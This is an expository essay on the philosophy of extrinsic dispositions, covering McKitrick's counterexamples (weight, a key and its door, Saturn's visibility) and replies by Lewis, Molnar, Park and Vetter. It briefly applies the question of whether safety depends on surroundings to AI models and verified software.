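# Extrinsic Dispositions and Whether Safety Depends on Surroundings

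## Dispositions, surroundings and the test of perfect duplicates

An object has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, would break if struck, and salt would dissolve in water. A disposition is extrinsic if an object has it partly because of what lies outside the object. Many philosophers assumed that dispositions depend on the object alone, so that an exact copy of a fragile glass would have to be fragile wherever it was. In 2003 the American philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, including a body's weight, a key's power to open a particular door and a city's vulnerability to attack.

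The dispute matters in practice because safety looks like a disposition too. When we call a chemical hazardous or an AI model safe, we are saying what it would do in circumstances that mostly have not arisen. Inspectors usually examine the thing itself rather than its surroundings. If two exact copies could differ in safety because their surroundings differed, no inspection of one copy alone, however thorough, would settle whether it was safe.

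### The fragile glass

When a blow breaks a glass, the blow is the stimulus, or trigger, and the breaking is the manifestation, the response that a fragile thing is disposed to give. A glass can sit in a cupboard for a century without breaking and still be fragile the whole time. Philosophers have found this puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that objects can differ in their dispositions because of what they would do, regardless of what they actually do.

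Ordinary words for dispositions leave out details. "Fragile", for example, doesn't specify whether the collapse of a house of cards counts as a manifestation, as shattering does, or whether twisting and shaking count as stimuli, as striking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates conventional dispositions, which have short names such as "fragile" and "soluble", from canonical ones, whose descriptions state the stimulus and the manifestation, such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck". "Safe" is a very conventional word because it specifies no stimulus, manifestation or victim, so people who disagree over whether something is safe may just have different ones in mind.

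Some objects are disposed to change something other than themselves. Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) compares glass with cyanide. When a hammer strikes a glass, the conspicuous change is in the glass, but when a person swallows cyanide, it is in the person. Most hazards are like cyanide in that they harm something other than the object that has the disposition.

A disposition normally has a causal basis, as the fragility of glass has its basis in molecular structure. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) explains a causal basis for fragility as a property that would combine with the striking to cause the breaking. Different fragile things can have different bases, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules.

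### Four marks of a disposition

How can anyone tell whether a property is a disposition at all? McKitrick's answer, which Park quotes at length, is a list of four marks. Fragility has all of them:

- It has a characteristic manifestation, breaking.
- Certain circumstances, such as a hammer blow, would typically bring that manifestation about.
- A counterfactual, meaning a statement about what would happen if something were the case, is typically true of fragile things: if something struck them, they would break.
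- There is a phrase of the form "the disposition to..." that names it: the disposition to break when struck.

Park treats the list as McKitrick's definition of a disposition. In the passage he quotes, McKitrick says more cautiously that a property with enough of the marks is "probably a disposition", and that the counterfactual need only be typically true.

The word "typically" is needed because a thing can have a disposition even when the matching counterfactual is false. According to what Lewis calls the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this analysis with the example of a machine that changes a wire at the moment something touches it. In Lewis's version, a live wire is attached to a fast circuit-breaker. The wire is disposed to deliver enough current,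 for long enough, to electrocute whoever touches it, but if somebody did touch it, the breaker would cut the current soon enough for the person to live. Lewis uses the word "finkish" for dispositions like this one, which vanish when tested.

None of the four marks concerns an object's internal makeup. A property could have a manifestation, triggering circumstances, a counterfactual and a suitable name, and an object might still have that property because of its surroundings. McKitrick's case depends on this possibility, and determining whether a property is intrinsic requires a separate test.

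### The duplicate test

To use an example from Theodore Sider's *Intrinsic Properties* (1996), having long hair is an intrinsic property and having a long-haired brother is an extrinsic one. In *Extrinsic properties* (1999, first published in 1983), Lewis lists shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic, and being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax, the crossroads at the centre of Oxford, as extrinsic. The later debate relies on the essay's test that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic properties when their surroundings differ.

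A property *P* is intrinsic if and only if, for any possible objects *x* and *y* that are duplicates, *x* has *P* exactly when *y* has *P*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses an example to show why merely possible duplicates have to count. Suppose that no man has ever weighed 500 kilograms. Then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are a popular man of 500 kilograms, so a test confined to actual things would wrongly count that property as intrinsic. Including possible men corrects this, because one such man could be popular and his duplicate friendless. The test can also be applied to a single object. McKitrick points out that a thing can be a duplicate of itself at an earlier time, so it is enough to imagine one object staying exactly as it is while its surroundings change.

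Lewis admits that the test is circular as a definition, because duplicates are things with the same intrinsic properties. To avoid this, he defined duplicates by a short list of "perfectly natural" properties, the basic ones that mark real similarities in the world. In the exact version given in Eddon's *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality* (2011), two objects are duplicates if and only if they share all their perfectly natural properties, and their parts can be paired so that the paired parts have the same natural properties and stand in the same natural relations.

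Even so, the test gives odd results in some cases. Being David Lewis seems to concern Lewis alone, but a perfect duplicate of Lewis would be somebody else, so the property comes out extrinsic. If mass has no upper limit, everything has the property of being such that something heavier is possible. That property looks extrinsic, but no duplicates could differ in it, so it comes out intrinsic. Eddon concludes that no account along Lewis's lines can succeed. Neither problem affects most dispositions, because a glass can be fragile or not, and fragility does not involve any particular individual. Dispositions whose descriptions name one individual, such as "the disposition to open this door", need more care.

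The test also assumes that we have decided where the object ends. A glass in a padded box and the same glass on a shelf are duplicates if the object is the glass alone, but not if it includes the packing. Lewis notes that when a yellow disc causes a sensation in someone, we can credit the disposition to the disc, to the person, or to "the two-part system" of both. He thinks the choice makes no difference in easy cases, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to certify the disc.

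### Why the laws have to stay the same

Two duplicates might exist under different laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a copy of a fragile glass in a world whose laws make it bend when struck and then recover its shape. If such copies counted, fragility would fail the duplicate test, and so would nearly every other disposition. The test therefore compares only duplicates under the same laws.

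Some philosophers think the proviso is unnecessary. They hold that a property such as negative charge consists in what it disposes things to do, so nothing could have the charge and behave otherwise, and the imagined world is impossible. Lewis insisted on the exception for laws but called it controversial and set it aside. The dispute does not affect the comparison of two machines in two factories, since both are subject to the same laws. Local conditions such as temperature, air pressure and the presence of other machines are not laws, so they count as surroundings and may vary between duplicates.

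### The Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis

The traditional view is called the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis. It holds that if two things, actual or merely possible, are exact intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature, then, in Lewis's words, "they are disposed alike".

Lewis applies this thesis to a story about a sorcerer who grows fond of one glass from a production line. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but resolves that if anything ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to stop it breaking. The glass would therefore not break if struck. But it is an exact duplicate of its unprotected neighbours, which are fragile, so by the thesis it is fragile too. Lewis also uses the thesis to reject the suggestion that the glass has a protective disposition of its own, a tendency to lose its fragility when struck. Its neighbours have no such tendency, so the glass has none either,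 and all its protection comes from the sorcerer.

The story shows how the thesis can be used, but it is not an argument for the thesis. Lewis acknowledges this, describing a "tug-of-war" between two plausible ideas, the simple conditional analysis and the principle that dispositions are intrinsic. He finds the conditional analysis clearly less compelling. A reader who finds it more compelling will see little in the example to change their mind.

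Besides Lewis, the best-known philosophers to hold that all dispositions are intrinsic are David Armstrong, George Molnar and Mark Johnston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Rom Harré, Hugh Mellor, J. L. Mackie and Alexander Bird, among others. They agree on little else about dispositions. Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, while Molnar, according to a review of the book *Powers* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, held that powers are intrinsic and also irreducible to any non-dispositional basis. Johnston's place on the list is less certain, since McKitrick reports his claim as one about causal bases. Gabriele Contessa, in a draft abstract from 2010, warns that philosophers often conflate the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic with the claim that all their causal bases are. The claims differ because the causal basis of an object's response could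 be intrinsic to the object while its surroundings still helped determine whether it had the disposition to respond that way.

The usual argument for the thesis starts from the glass in the cupboard. A power can be real without manifesting, so, the argument goes, a thing can have one even if nothing else exists. David Yates (2015) reports this argument in *Is Powerful Causation an Internal Relation?* and finds a difficulty in it. If a power is intrinsic, something could have it in an otherwise empty world. But water's power to dissolve salt is the power it is partly because of salt's power to dissolve in water. On the Aristotelian view that a property exists only in a world where something has it, water's power would not exist in a world where nothing had salt's. The argument also has a simpler weakness. A glass can be fragile without breaking, which shows that fragility does not depend on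 breaking, but it does not follow that no disposition depends on a thing's surroundings.

McKitrick's denial is modest by comparison, because the thesis covers every disposition and a single counterexample would refute it. The counterexample must be a genuine disposition that only one of two duplicates under the same laws has. She does not need to show that fragility is extrinsic, or that most dispositions are. She offers six counterexamples, and a defender of the thesis has to answer each one, either by denying that the property is a disposition or by arguing that the duplicates do not really differ in it.

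The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the thesis has turned out to be false, which goes further than the debate warrants. Park rejects all six examples and proposes that an object has a disposition if and only if it would, under some condition, interact with another object in a certain manner. He infers that dispositions are intrinsic, because the glass would stay fragile even if someone destroyed the hammer. The inference holds for the glass, but his definition does not make every disposition intrinsic, since whether an object would interact in a given manner can depend on what is next to it. McKitrick has kept her view, and the *Conclusion* of her 2018 book *Dispositional Pluralism* describes the evidence for extrinsic dispositions as comparable to the evidence for intrinsic ones. Some of the disagreement may be about what the word "disposition" covers. In *Dispositions and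 Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) reserve "powers" for properties that philosophers posit to explain how things are disposed to behave, and take dispositions to be the relatively uncontroversial properties of being so disposed. Someone could therefore hold that all powers are intrinsic but some dispositions are not.

### Having a disposition and manifesting it

Every disposition depends on surroundings to manifest. A glass does not break until something strikes it, and cyanide in an empty room poisons no one. This is generally accepted, and it does not make fragility or toxicity extrinsic. A disposition is extrinsic only if whether an object has it depends on the object's surroundings. To test this, we keep the object the same, change its surroundings, and consider whether it has lost the disposition or still has it but lacks the conditions to manifest it.

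The same change in surroundings can often be described either as removing a disposition or as removing a circumstance that the disposition's stimulus includes. A match in a sealed chamber without oxygen may no longer be disposed to light when struck. Or it may be as flammable as ever, because flammability was always a disposition to light when struck *in oxygen*. Most people would choose the second description, and the same approach works in many other cases. Including enough of the surroundings in the stimulus replaces a disposition that duplicates can differ in with a closely related one that they must share. For example, philosophers who defend the simple conditional analysis say that a glass in protective packing is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing.

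"This saw will not injure its operator" and "this saw will not injure its operator while the guard is in place" ascribe different dispositions. Suppose two identical saws are in different workshops, and only one workshop has a separate guard bolted to the bench. The saws can differ in the first disposition but are much less likely to differ in the second. However, the second sentence doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know whether the bench has a guard.

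### Two senses of "safety property"

In ordinary use, a safety property of a system is its disposition not to cause harm. The phrase has a narrower meaning in program verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications. There, a safety property is a requirement that some stated bad event never occurs in any run of a program, where a run is the sequence of states the program goes through. More exactly, any run that violates the requirement does so by some definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "The program never divides by zero" is a safety property in this sense, even if dividing by zero would harm no one.

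Whether safety depends on surroundings is a question about the disposition not to cause harm. The verifier's notion helps answer it because a proof can cover every run, including those nobody has observed, but the proof rules out only the event that somebody specified. For example, a team might prove that a traffic-light controller never commands green for both roads at a junction, then install exact copies at two junctions. If an electrician at one junction swaps the connections to one road's red and green lamps, drivers on both roads there will sometimes see green together, even though the proof still holds for both controllers. Anyone who accepts the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis must say that the two controllers have the same dispositions and that only the junctions differ. McKitrick's view allows that one of the controllers has become dangerous without any intrinsic change.

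## Weight: one body in two gravitational fields

An astronaut who lands on the Moon weighs about a sixth of what they weighed on Earth, though their body hasn't changed. Few people would deny that weight is extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its article on intrinsic and extrinsic properties with mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as an example of an extrinsic one, and *Intrinsic and extrinsic properties* introduces the distinction with the same pair. Weight is a counterexample to the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis only if it is also a disposition.

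McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, takes an example from Stephen Yablo's *Intrinsicness* (2014), an essay first published in 1999, in which weight is a disposition by definition. It defines weight and mass by what a scale would read:

- An object has weight *n* if and only if it is disposed to press on a properly constructed scale so that the scale reads *n* pounds in the *local* gravitational field.
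- An object has mass *n* if and only if it is disposed to press on such a scale so that the scale reads *n* pounds in a gravitational field *of strength f*, where *f* is some fixed value, such as the strength at the Earth's surface.

A physicist would call weight a force and would not define mass by a scale. McKitrick says it doesn't matter whether the definitions capture what we ordinarily mean, because the argument needs only the two properties they describe. Weight in this sense has all four marks of a disposition. Its manifestation is the reading, and its triggering circumstance is being placed on the scale. The counterfactual is that the scale would read *n* if the object were on it, and the definition supplies a phrase of the form "the disposition to...".

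The definition of weight fixes the scale but lets the "local" gravitational field vary. The scale must be "properly constructed", so a faulty bathroom scale does not change anybody's weight. It must also be a spring scale, because a balance with metal counterweights would give the same result on the Moon, where the weaker field pulls less on both pans.

### The response function

The Earth's field has a strength of about 9.81 newtons per kilogram at the surface, and the Moon's about 1.62. To find an object's weight in newtons, we multiply its mass by the strength of the field. For a body of 70 kilograms:

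- on Earth, 70 × 9.81 ≈ 687 newtons
- on the Moon, 70 × 1.62 ≈ 113 newtons

The same law of gravitation holds in both places, so the duplicate test is fair here. A duplicate placed on the Moon would differ from the original in weight but not in mass. Even mass may not be intrinsic, because elementary particles get their mass from the Higgs field, which fills all of space and so lies partly outside them. But that field is the same on the Earth and the Moon, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

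The two duplicates do share a response function, which gives, for each possible environment, what an object would do or cause there. If *g* is the strength of the field, the response function of our body is *R*(*g*) = 70*g*. Every duplicate of the body has this function, wherever it is. Duplicates can differ in the function's value at their actual location, which is 687 for one and 113 for the other.

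McKitrick's "mass" is the value of this function at one stated field strength. One value is enough to calculate the others because the function is simple multiplication. Few dispositions allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions that pair many stimuli with many responses, such as an electron's charge, which disposes it to experience different forces depending on the other charge and its distance. Physics has a formula for the electron too, but nobody has one for predicting how a glass will respond to twisting from how it responded to a blow.

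We can use the response function to split a claim about weight into two claims. "This body weighs 113 newtons" becomes "this body's response function is 70*g*, and it is in a field of strength 1.62". The first claim is about an intrinsic property of the body, and the second is about its location. A defender of the thesis can then say that only the first describes a disposition.

### What the conversion leaves out

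The conversion does not show that weight is intrinsic, because it also works on properties that nobody thinks are intrinsic. Being six metres from a rhododendron is a standard example of an extrinsic property in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Yet a rule can assign "yes" or "no" to each arrangement of rhododendrons around an object, and the same rule applies to the object's duplicates.

It also loses a grouping we often need. A body of 424 kilograms on the Moon weighs the same 687 newtons as a body of 70 kilograms on Earth, so either would bring down a platform that gives way at 500 newtons. The 70-kilogram body's duplicate on the Moon would not, although it has exactly the same response function. For somebody building platforms, the useful property is the one the first two bodies share and the duplicate lacks.

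We also have to decide what counts as the environment. McKitrick mentions the weightless astronaut in outer space. At the height of a space station, about 400 kilometres up, the Earth's field still has nearly nine-tenths of its surface strength, and the formula gives about 610 newtons for our body. But a scale on board would read zero, because the scale and the astronaut are falling together. The function 70*g* is correct only for a scale that something holds still against the field. To write down a response function, one has to know which features of the surroundings make a difference, and examining the object will not reveal whether any have been left out.

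Philosophers of mind have tried the same conversion on thoughts, with less success. Hilary Putnam argued that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. He imagined a twin of Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. A duplicate of an Earth-dweller living there would think about that liquid and not about water. In 1987 Jerry Fodor proposed that the duplicates still share a "narrow" content, a function from contexts to ordinary contents. The function yields a thought about water on Earth and a thought about the other liquid on the twin planet.

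Robert Stalnaker objected that this describes what the function is supposed to do without explaining how to specify it, or how what is in the head determines it. *What's in the head* (2025), a university handout on Stalnaker's essay, uses footprints as a comparison. A mark in sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. If we redefine a footprint as a foot-shaped mark, whatever its cause, then being a footprint no longer depends on how the mark was made. But it still depends on what shape feet normally have, which is a fact about things other than the sand. So a definition meant to remove dependence on the surroundings may remove only some of it.

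The course notes *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004) raise a further difficulty about whether the thinker may change from one context to the next. If not, only exact duplicates share a narrow content, and it explains very little about people in general. If so, the same brain state might have an unrelated meaning in another context, and people who share a narrow content may have nothing interesting in common. Weight largely avoids these problems. Bodies of very different makeup can have the same mass, and we can measure a body's mass without a scale by seeing how hard it is to push. The formula for weight still stops applying in extreme cases, since a neutron star's gravity would crush a body before anyone could weigh it.

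### Does "weighs 120 pounds" change its meaning?

McKitrick argues that weighing 120 pounds is a disposition that a thing can lose without any intrinsic change. A traveller who weighs 120 pounds on Earth does not weigh 120 pounds on the Moon, despite being intrinsically unchanged.

An objector can answer that the argument uses "weighs 120 pounds" in two senses as though they were one. When we talk about Earth, the phrase means being disposed to produce a reading of 120 in the Earth's field. The traveller still has that disposition on the Moon, since a scale back on Earth would read 120 if the traveller stood on it. When we talk about the Moon, the phrase means being disposed to produce a reading of 120 in the Moon's field. The traveller lacked that disposition even before leaving, because a scale on the Moon would have read about 20. So on either meaning, the traveller doesn't lose a disposition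 by going to the Moon.

Other words for dispositions do shift in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that "poisonous" names one disposition when we are talking about humans and another when we are talking about dogs. McKitrick agrees, and imagines a planet whose inhabitants feed on cyanide. We might say that cyanide is not poisonous there, but it would still be poisonous to humans.

McKitrick even accuses an ally of equivocation. In 1977 A. D. Smith described a sturdy wooden block that astronauts take to Neptune, where it shatters when one of them knocks it to the ground. Smith thought it made sense to say that the block had become fragile without changing internally. McKitrick replies that the block was always disposed to shatter when dropped in Neptune's conditions, and that "fragile" names one disposition on Earth and another on Neptune. If that reply works for the block, it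 is fair to ask why the same reply doesn't work for the traveller.

The reply turns on the word "local". Someone can use "the local gravitational field" rigidly, to mean one particular field, such as the Earth's, even when talking about a person on the Moon. But it can also mean whichever field the person is in. On that reading there is a third disposition, which the objector left out:

| Disposition to make a scale read 120 pounds | Traveller on Earth | Traveller on the Moon |
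|---|---|---|
| in the Earth's field | has it | has it |
| in the Moon's field | lacks it | lacks it |
| in the local field, whichever that is | has it | lacks it |

McKitrick uses "weight" for the third disposition and appeals to ordinary speech, since we say that astronauts weigh less on the Moon. The disposition in the top row is mass, according to the definitions.

This answers the charge of equivocation. "Weighs 120 pounds" need not change its meaning between the Earth and the Moon, just as "the tallest person in the room" does not change its meaning when somebody taller walks in. But the reply makes extrinsic dispositions very easy to find. We could define "local fragility" as the disposition to break when struck in whatever conditions prevail, and Smith's block would acquire it on Neptune. Weight and fragility then differ only in whether the English word happens to name the extrinsic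 property or the intrinsic one.

The complaint that such properties are artificial hardly applies to weight, since "weight" is an ordinary word and the local field really does pull on the body. McKitrick also questions the complaint itself. She considers a red cape that is "disposed to provoke the nearest animal" when that animal is a bull but not when it is a rabbit, and asks by what standard the disposition to provoke bulls is any more natural.

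### The contents of a pocket

In the 2003 paper, McKitrick also describes water that is disposed to dissolve "the contents of my pocket". Suppose the pocket contains a lump of salt, which its owner replaces with a pebble at noon. If the phrase refers to that lump of salt, the water has the disposition both before and after noon. If it refers to whatever is in the pocket at the time, the water loses the disposition at noon, although nothing has happened to the water.

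The shifting reading passes every test that weight passes. It has a manifestation, a triggering circumstance (someone drops the contents into the water) and a counterfactual that is true in the morning and false in the afternoon. So anyone who accepts weight as an extrinsic disposition because it has the four marks has to accept this one too.

Still, the examples differ in a way that the marks do not capture. When the traveller goes to the Moon, the force on the traveller's body changes. When the owner of the pocket swaps salt for a pebble, the water might be a thousand miles away, and no force on it changes. Someone could reasonably count weight as a disposition but not the power over the pocket. They would need a further condition to justify this, perhaps that the relevant surroundings act on the object. Park does not draw this distinction. He treats both examples like that of a key, which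 he argues can be explained entirely by intrinsic powers.

### When Saturn is visible

An astronomer who says that Saturn will be visible tonight for the first time this year means that people will be able to see it from where they are. In this sense, Saturn can become visible or stop being visible without any intrinsic change. In another sense, the astronomer's statement would be false, because Saturn has been visible all year to anyone who might have been close to it, in good light and with nothing in the way.

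Here too an objector can try to include the surroundings in the disposition. They might say that Saturn is disposed only to be visible from a certain vantage point, and that it keeps this disposition all year. McKitrick answers that an astronomer who expects Saturn to be visible again in six months, when the Earth is on the other side of its orbit, isn't talking about visibility from one vantage point. The same goes for a room with bright spots and dark corners. Everything in it is visible in bright light and invisible in the dark, but someone who asks what is visible wants to know what they could see in the current lighting.

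A subtler objection, which McKitrick credits to Steve Masterson, is that this kind of visibility consists of an intrinsic disposition plus being in the right light. This is the same analysis that split weight into a response function and a location. McKitrick calls it "a nice analysis" but argues that the combined property is still a disposition because it has the marks of one.

Park objects that Saturn has no disposition to be seen, because his definition requires an interaction that changes both objects. He is right that looking at Saturn does not change it, since the light left the planet more than an hour before it reached the astronomer's eye. But the requirement seems too strict, because it would also deny that a distant star is disposed to leave a mark on a photographic plate. It also gives Park no reason to reject weight as a disposition, because a body and a scale press on each other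 and both change shape slightly.

Weight is therefore a better example for McKitrick than either Saturn or the pocket. Duplicates under the same laws can differ in weight, and weight has every mark on her list. Her opponents can point to an underlying intrinsic disposition which, together with the strength of the field, is enough to predict the reading. They have not shown that this disposition is the same property as weight, and the platform that holds one duplicate and collapses under the other is a reason to think it isn't. They can still refuse to call weight a disposition, but McKitrick answers in the thesis that if they grant everything else about such properties, the disagreement is merely verbal.

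## A key and the one door it opens

A house key, unlike a traveller's body on the Moon, can lose a power without anything acting on it. If a locksmith replaces the front door's lock while the key is in a coat pocket across town, the key can no longer open that door.

In 1984, the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a key that had both the power to open locks of a certain design and the power to open his front door. Only a real change in the key, such as a change of shape, could end the first power, but a new lock on the door would be enough to end the second.

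In a common type of door lock, a row of spring-loaded pins stops a cylinder from turning. Each pin is in two pieces, and the right key lifts every pin until the gap between its pieces lines up with the edge of the cylinder, which can then turn. Leaving aside bolts and chains, a key opens a door if and only if its notches match the pins in the door's lock. If a locksmith replaces the lock with one whose pins are arranged differently, the key no longer opens the door, even though it is a perfect duplicate of what it was before. McKitrick therefore concludes that the key's power to open the door is an extrinsic disposition.

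Shoemaker called the key's power to open its door a "mere-Cambridge power". The name goes back to the British philosopher Peter Geach, who noticed that some Cambridge philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, counted a thing as changing whenever a statement about it was true at one time and false at another. By that standard, a mother changes when her son grows taller than her, even if her own height stays the same. A mere-Cambridge power is one that a thing can gain or lose in this way, without any change in the thing itself.

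Calling the key's power to open the door "extrinsic" can mislead, because the power depends partly on the key's own notches. A teaspoon could not open the door, whoever owned it and wherever it was kept. Barbara Vetter (2010), in *Potentiality and Possibility*, describes a Cambridge property as one that a thing has purely because of facts about entirely separate things, and the key's power does not fit that description.

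The example is much older than Shoemaker. In a 1666 passage quoted in James Bucknell's doctoral thesis *Dispositions* (2015), the chemist Robert Boyle imagines somebody making the first lock and then the first key. Boyle wrote that each was only a piece of iron of a certain shape, but once both existed, each gained "a new capacity" with nothing added to it. Boyle was attacking the medieval doctrine that every quality of a body is a distinct entity inside it.

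### Molnar: a true sentence without an extra power

George Molnar replied to Boyle in *Powers* (2003) by distinguishing predicates, which are phrases that are true or false of things, from the properties things really have. Some predicates correspond to no property. "Is such that the Duke of Wellington is mortal" is true of every teapot, but Molnar did not think this gave teapots an additional property. He also thought that the predicates for extrinsic dispositions correspond to no extrinsic powers.

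Vetter writes an imaginary speech in which Molnar applies this to Shoemaker's key. The key has the power to open any door with a lock of a certain shape, and would have it even if no such door existed. The door has a lock of that shape, so it has the power to be opened by keys like this one. Together these facts make it true that the key has the power to open this door, so a further power directed at this door in particular would be redundant.

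Molnar's best support for this is a comparison with mountains. If God created Mount Everest and K2 and gave each its height, God would not also have to create the fact that Everest is taller. Philosophers call a relation like "taller than" *founded* because it holds in virtue of properties that each thing has by itself. Distance is not founded. Bucknell's example is the Dog on the Tuckerbox, a statue five miles from the Australian town of Gundagai. Somebody could move the statue three miles down the road without altering it or the town in any other way.

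To see which sort of relation connects keys and locks, Molnar imagines a locksmith making a new key. Some existing locks become openable at that moment and others do not, though the locksmith has touched none of them. This must be because the key's shape matches only some of the locks. Matching is a founded relation, like being taller, so a lock's openability consists only in the shapes of the lock and the key.

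Bucknell accepts this argument and concludes that such dispositions reduce to the intrinsic properties of their bearers. But the argument reduces the key's power to the properties of both the key and the door. Being taller than K2 depends only on two heights, yet it is an extrinsic property of Everest, because an exact copy of Everest would lack it if K2 were the taller mountain. The key's power is extrinsic for the same reason, so someone who believes in extrinsic dispositions should expect this sort of reduction.

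The lock raises another difficulty. After the locksmith's visit, the K-lock may be sitting undamaged in the back of a van, and the key still matches it. No shape has changed, only the lock's position, and position is the standard example of something that is *not* founded. Molnar can avoid the difficulty by counting the lock as part of the door, so that replacing it is an intrinsic change in the door. But then the success of the reduction depends on where we decide the door ends.

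Molnar adapted a further argument from Leibniz. Some early modern philosophers held that God is the only cause, so that God moves a billiard ball when a cue strikes it. Leibniz objected that this turns every event into a miracle, because what things do no longer depends on what they are like. Molnar inferred that any non-miraculous explanation must appeal to the intrinsic properties of the things involved. Bucknell points out that this reasoning wrongly assumes that whatever explains a thing's behaviour belongs to the thing's identity. A new cricket ball leaves a red mark on the bat because it is red, but it would be the same ball if somebody painted it blue. Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out extrinsic dispositions. McKitrick can explain why the door opened by citing the shapes of the key and the lock, each of which is intrinsic to the object that has it.

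Bucknell also proposes that there was only ever one power, which Shoemaker described in two ways. "The power to open my front door" can refer to the power to open K-locks, just as "the world's fastest shearer" can refer to Jackie Howe. But the comparison works against the proposal. If somebody else shears faster, Howe is still Howe, but he loses a distinction that the newcomer gains. Similarly, when the lock changes, the old key loses something that the new key gains. This cannot be the power to open K-locks, because the old key keeps that power and the new key never has it.

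### McKitrick: derived powers and unnatural ones

When a tenant loses a key, a careful landlord changes the lock. The landlord cannot do anything to the lost key and does not need to, because the new lock ends the key's power to open the flat, wherever the key is and whoever has it. The key still has the power to open K-locks, but that no longer matters to anyone who lives in the flat.

This is the practical case for McKitrick's view. Molnar may be right that the key's power to open the door derives from other properties, but a power can be derived and still be a disposition, as most familiar dispositions are. In *Potentialities as properties* (2020), McKitrick explains that salt is soluble because ionic bonds hold its sodium and chlorine together, and that these bonds form because of electric charge. If being derived disqualified the key's power, it would also disqualify solubility, and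 nobody concludes that salt is not really soluble.

An opponent can reply that the trouble with the key's power is that it is unnatural, not that it is derived. In Lewis's terms, charge is a natural property and "able to open the door of 14 Mill Lane" is not. Bucknell attributes a version of this view to Alexander Bird, who agrees with Lewis that duplicates must share all their natural properties. Duplicates can differ in weight, so on this view weight is not a natural property, and by the same reasoning neither is the key's power to open the door.

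This argument against extrinsic dispositions is circular. If we define duplicates as things that share all their natural properties, then any property that duplicates can differ in is automatically not natural. The argument shows only that the key's power is extrinsic, which McKitrick said at the start. The standard is also too strict. On Bird's account, the real, natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as charge, mass and spin. Fragility is not among them, because fragile things can break for different reasons.

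The objection would be stronger under a looser standard, on which a natural property only has to make the things that have it fairly similar. Many fragile things share an internal feature, such as weak bonds, but yesterday's key to the flat and today's may have quite different notches, and nothing connects them except the door. This is a real difference, but being poisonous is also a disposition, and poisons are just as varied. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while some snake venoms stop the blood from clotting. McKitrick's question about the red cape and the bull applies here too.

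In the 2018 book *Dispositional Pluralism*, McKitrick abandons the idea that all dispositions share a single profile. According to a University of Nebraska–Lincoln summary, they are all dispositions because they are connected to a certain kind of counterfactual fact, though statements about dispositions do not reduce to counterfactuals. By that test, the key's power over the door easily counts as a disposition, but so does the water's power over the contents of a pocket.

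### Vetter: what the key and the door can do together

Vetter agrees with McKitrick that the key has an extrinsic power and with Molnar about where that power comes from. Her broad notion of *potentiality* covers dispositions, abilities and anything else an object can do or undergo. She defines a potentiality by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus.

Several things can have a potentiality together, which Vetter calls a joint potentiality. Two people, for example, can have the ability to see each other. Each member of a crowd might panic and run, but only the crowd can stampede. Martin Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, lists an example from Vetter's later book on the subject (2015), in which a boron rod and a pile of uranium together have a certain potentiality to undergo a chain reaction. Boron absorbs neutrons, so this potentiality depends on both the rod and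 the uranium.

For Shoemaker's key, the account has three steps:

1. The key has an intrinsic potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, and the door has an intrinsic potentiality to be opened by keys of a matching shape.
2. These combine, so that key and door have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door. It is intrinsic to the pair.
3. Because the key shares in this joint potentiality, it has by itself an extrinsic potentiality to open the door.

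Step 2 means that an exact copy of both the key and the door, lock included, would also have the joint potentiality. The locksmith ends that potentiality by altering one of the two. In step 3, the joint potentiality *grounds* the key's own, as Koslicki puts it in a summary of the theory in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*. This means that the key has its power to open the door in virtue of what the two can do together.

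The key and the door can be far apart. Vetter thinks that a glass and its packing could have joint potentialities even at opposite ends of the universe, so a key across town can still have the power to open the door. But both must exist. A person's potentiality to sit on something is intrinsic, because it doesn't depend on any particular chair. A potentiality to sit on *this* chair is extrinsic, and it ends if somebody burns the chair. By the same reasoning, the key would lose its power to open the front door if a fire destroyed the door, even if the key survived.

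Vetter agrees with almost everything in the speech she wrote for Molnar. Both accept that the key and the door have certain intrinsic powers, and that these are enough to make the sentence about the key true. They would also make the same predictions about which keys turn in which locks. But when other properties fully account for a property, Molnar denies that it exists, while Vetter accepts that it does. She therefore describes the disagreement as one "about parsimony", and does not try to settle it. In the 2015 book, according to McKitrick's quotations, Vetter is "maximally liberal" about which properties exist, and does not reject a property because it is grounded in others. Pickup adds that the extrinsic potentialities are not meant to add to the fundamental description of the world.

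Molnar could answer that the longer list contains some strange entries. In Vetter's theory, any objects can have joint potentialities, and the manifestation may concern only some of them. So the key, the door and a teapot in Peru jointly have a potentiality for the key to open the door. By step 3, the teapot then has an extrinsic potentiality to be such that the key opens the door. Vetter accepts properties of this sort, though she admits she did not like the conclusion at first, because she can find no sharp line between contributing to an outcome and merely existing while it happens. The cases at either end are still clear enough, since the key helps open the door and the teapot does not, so only the key is a security risk.

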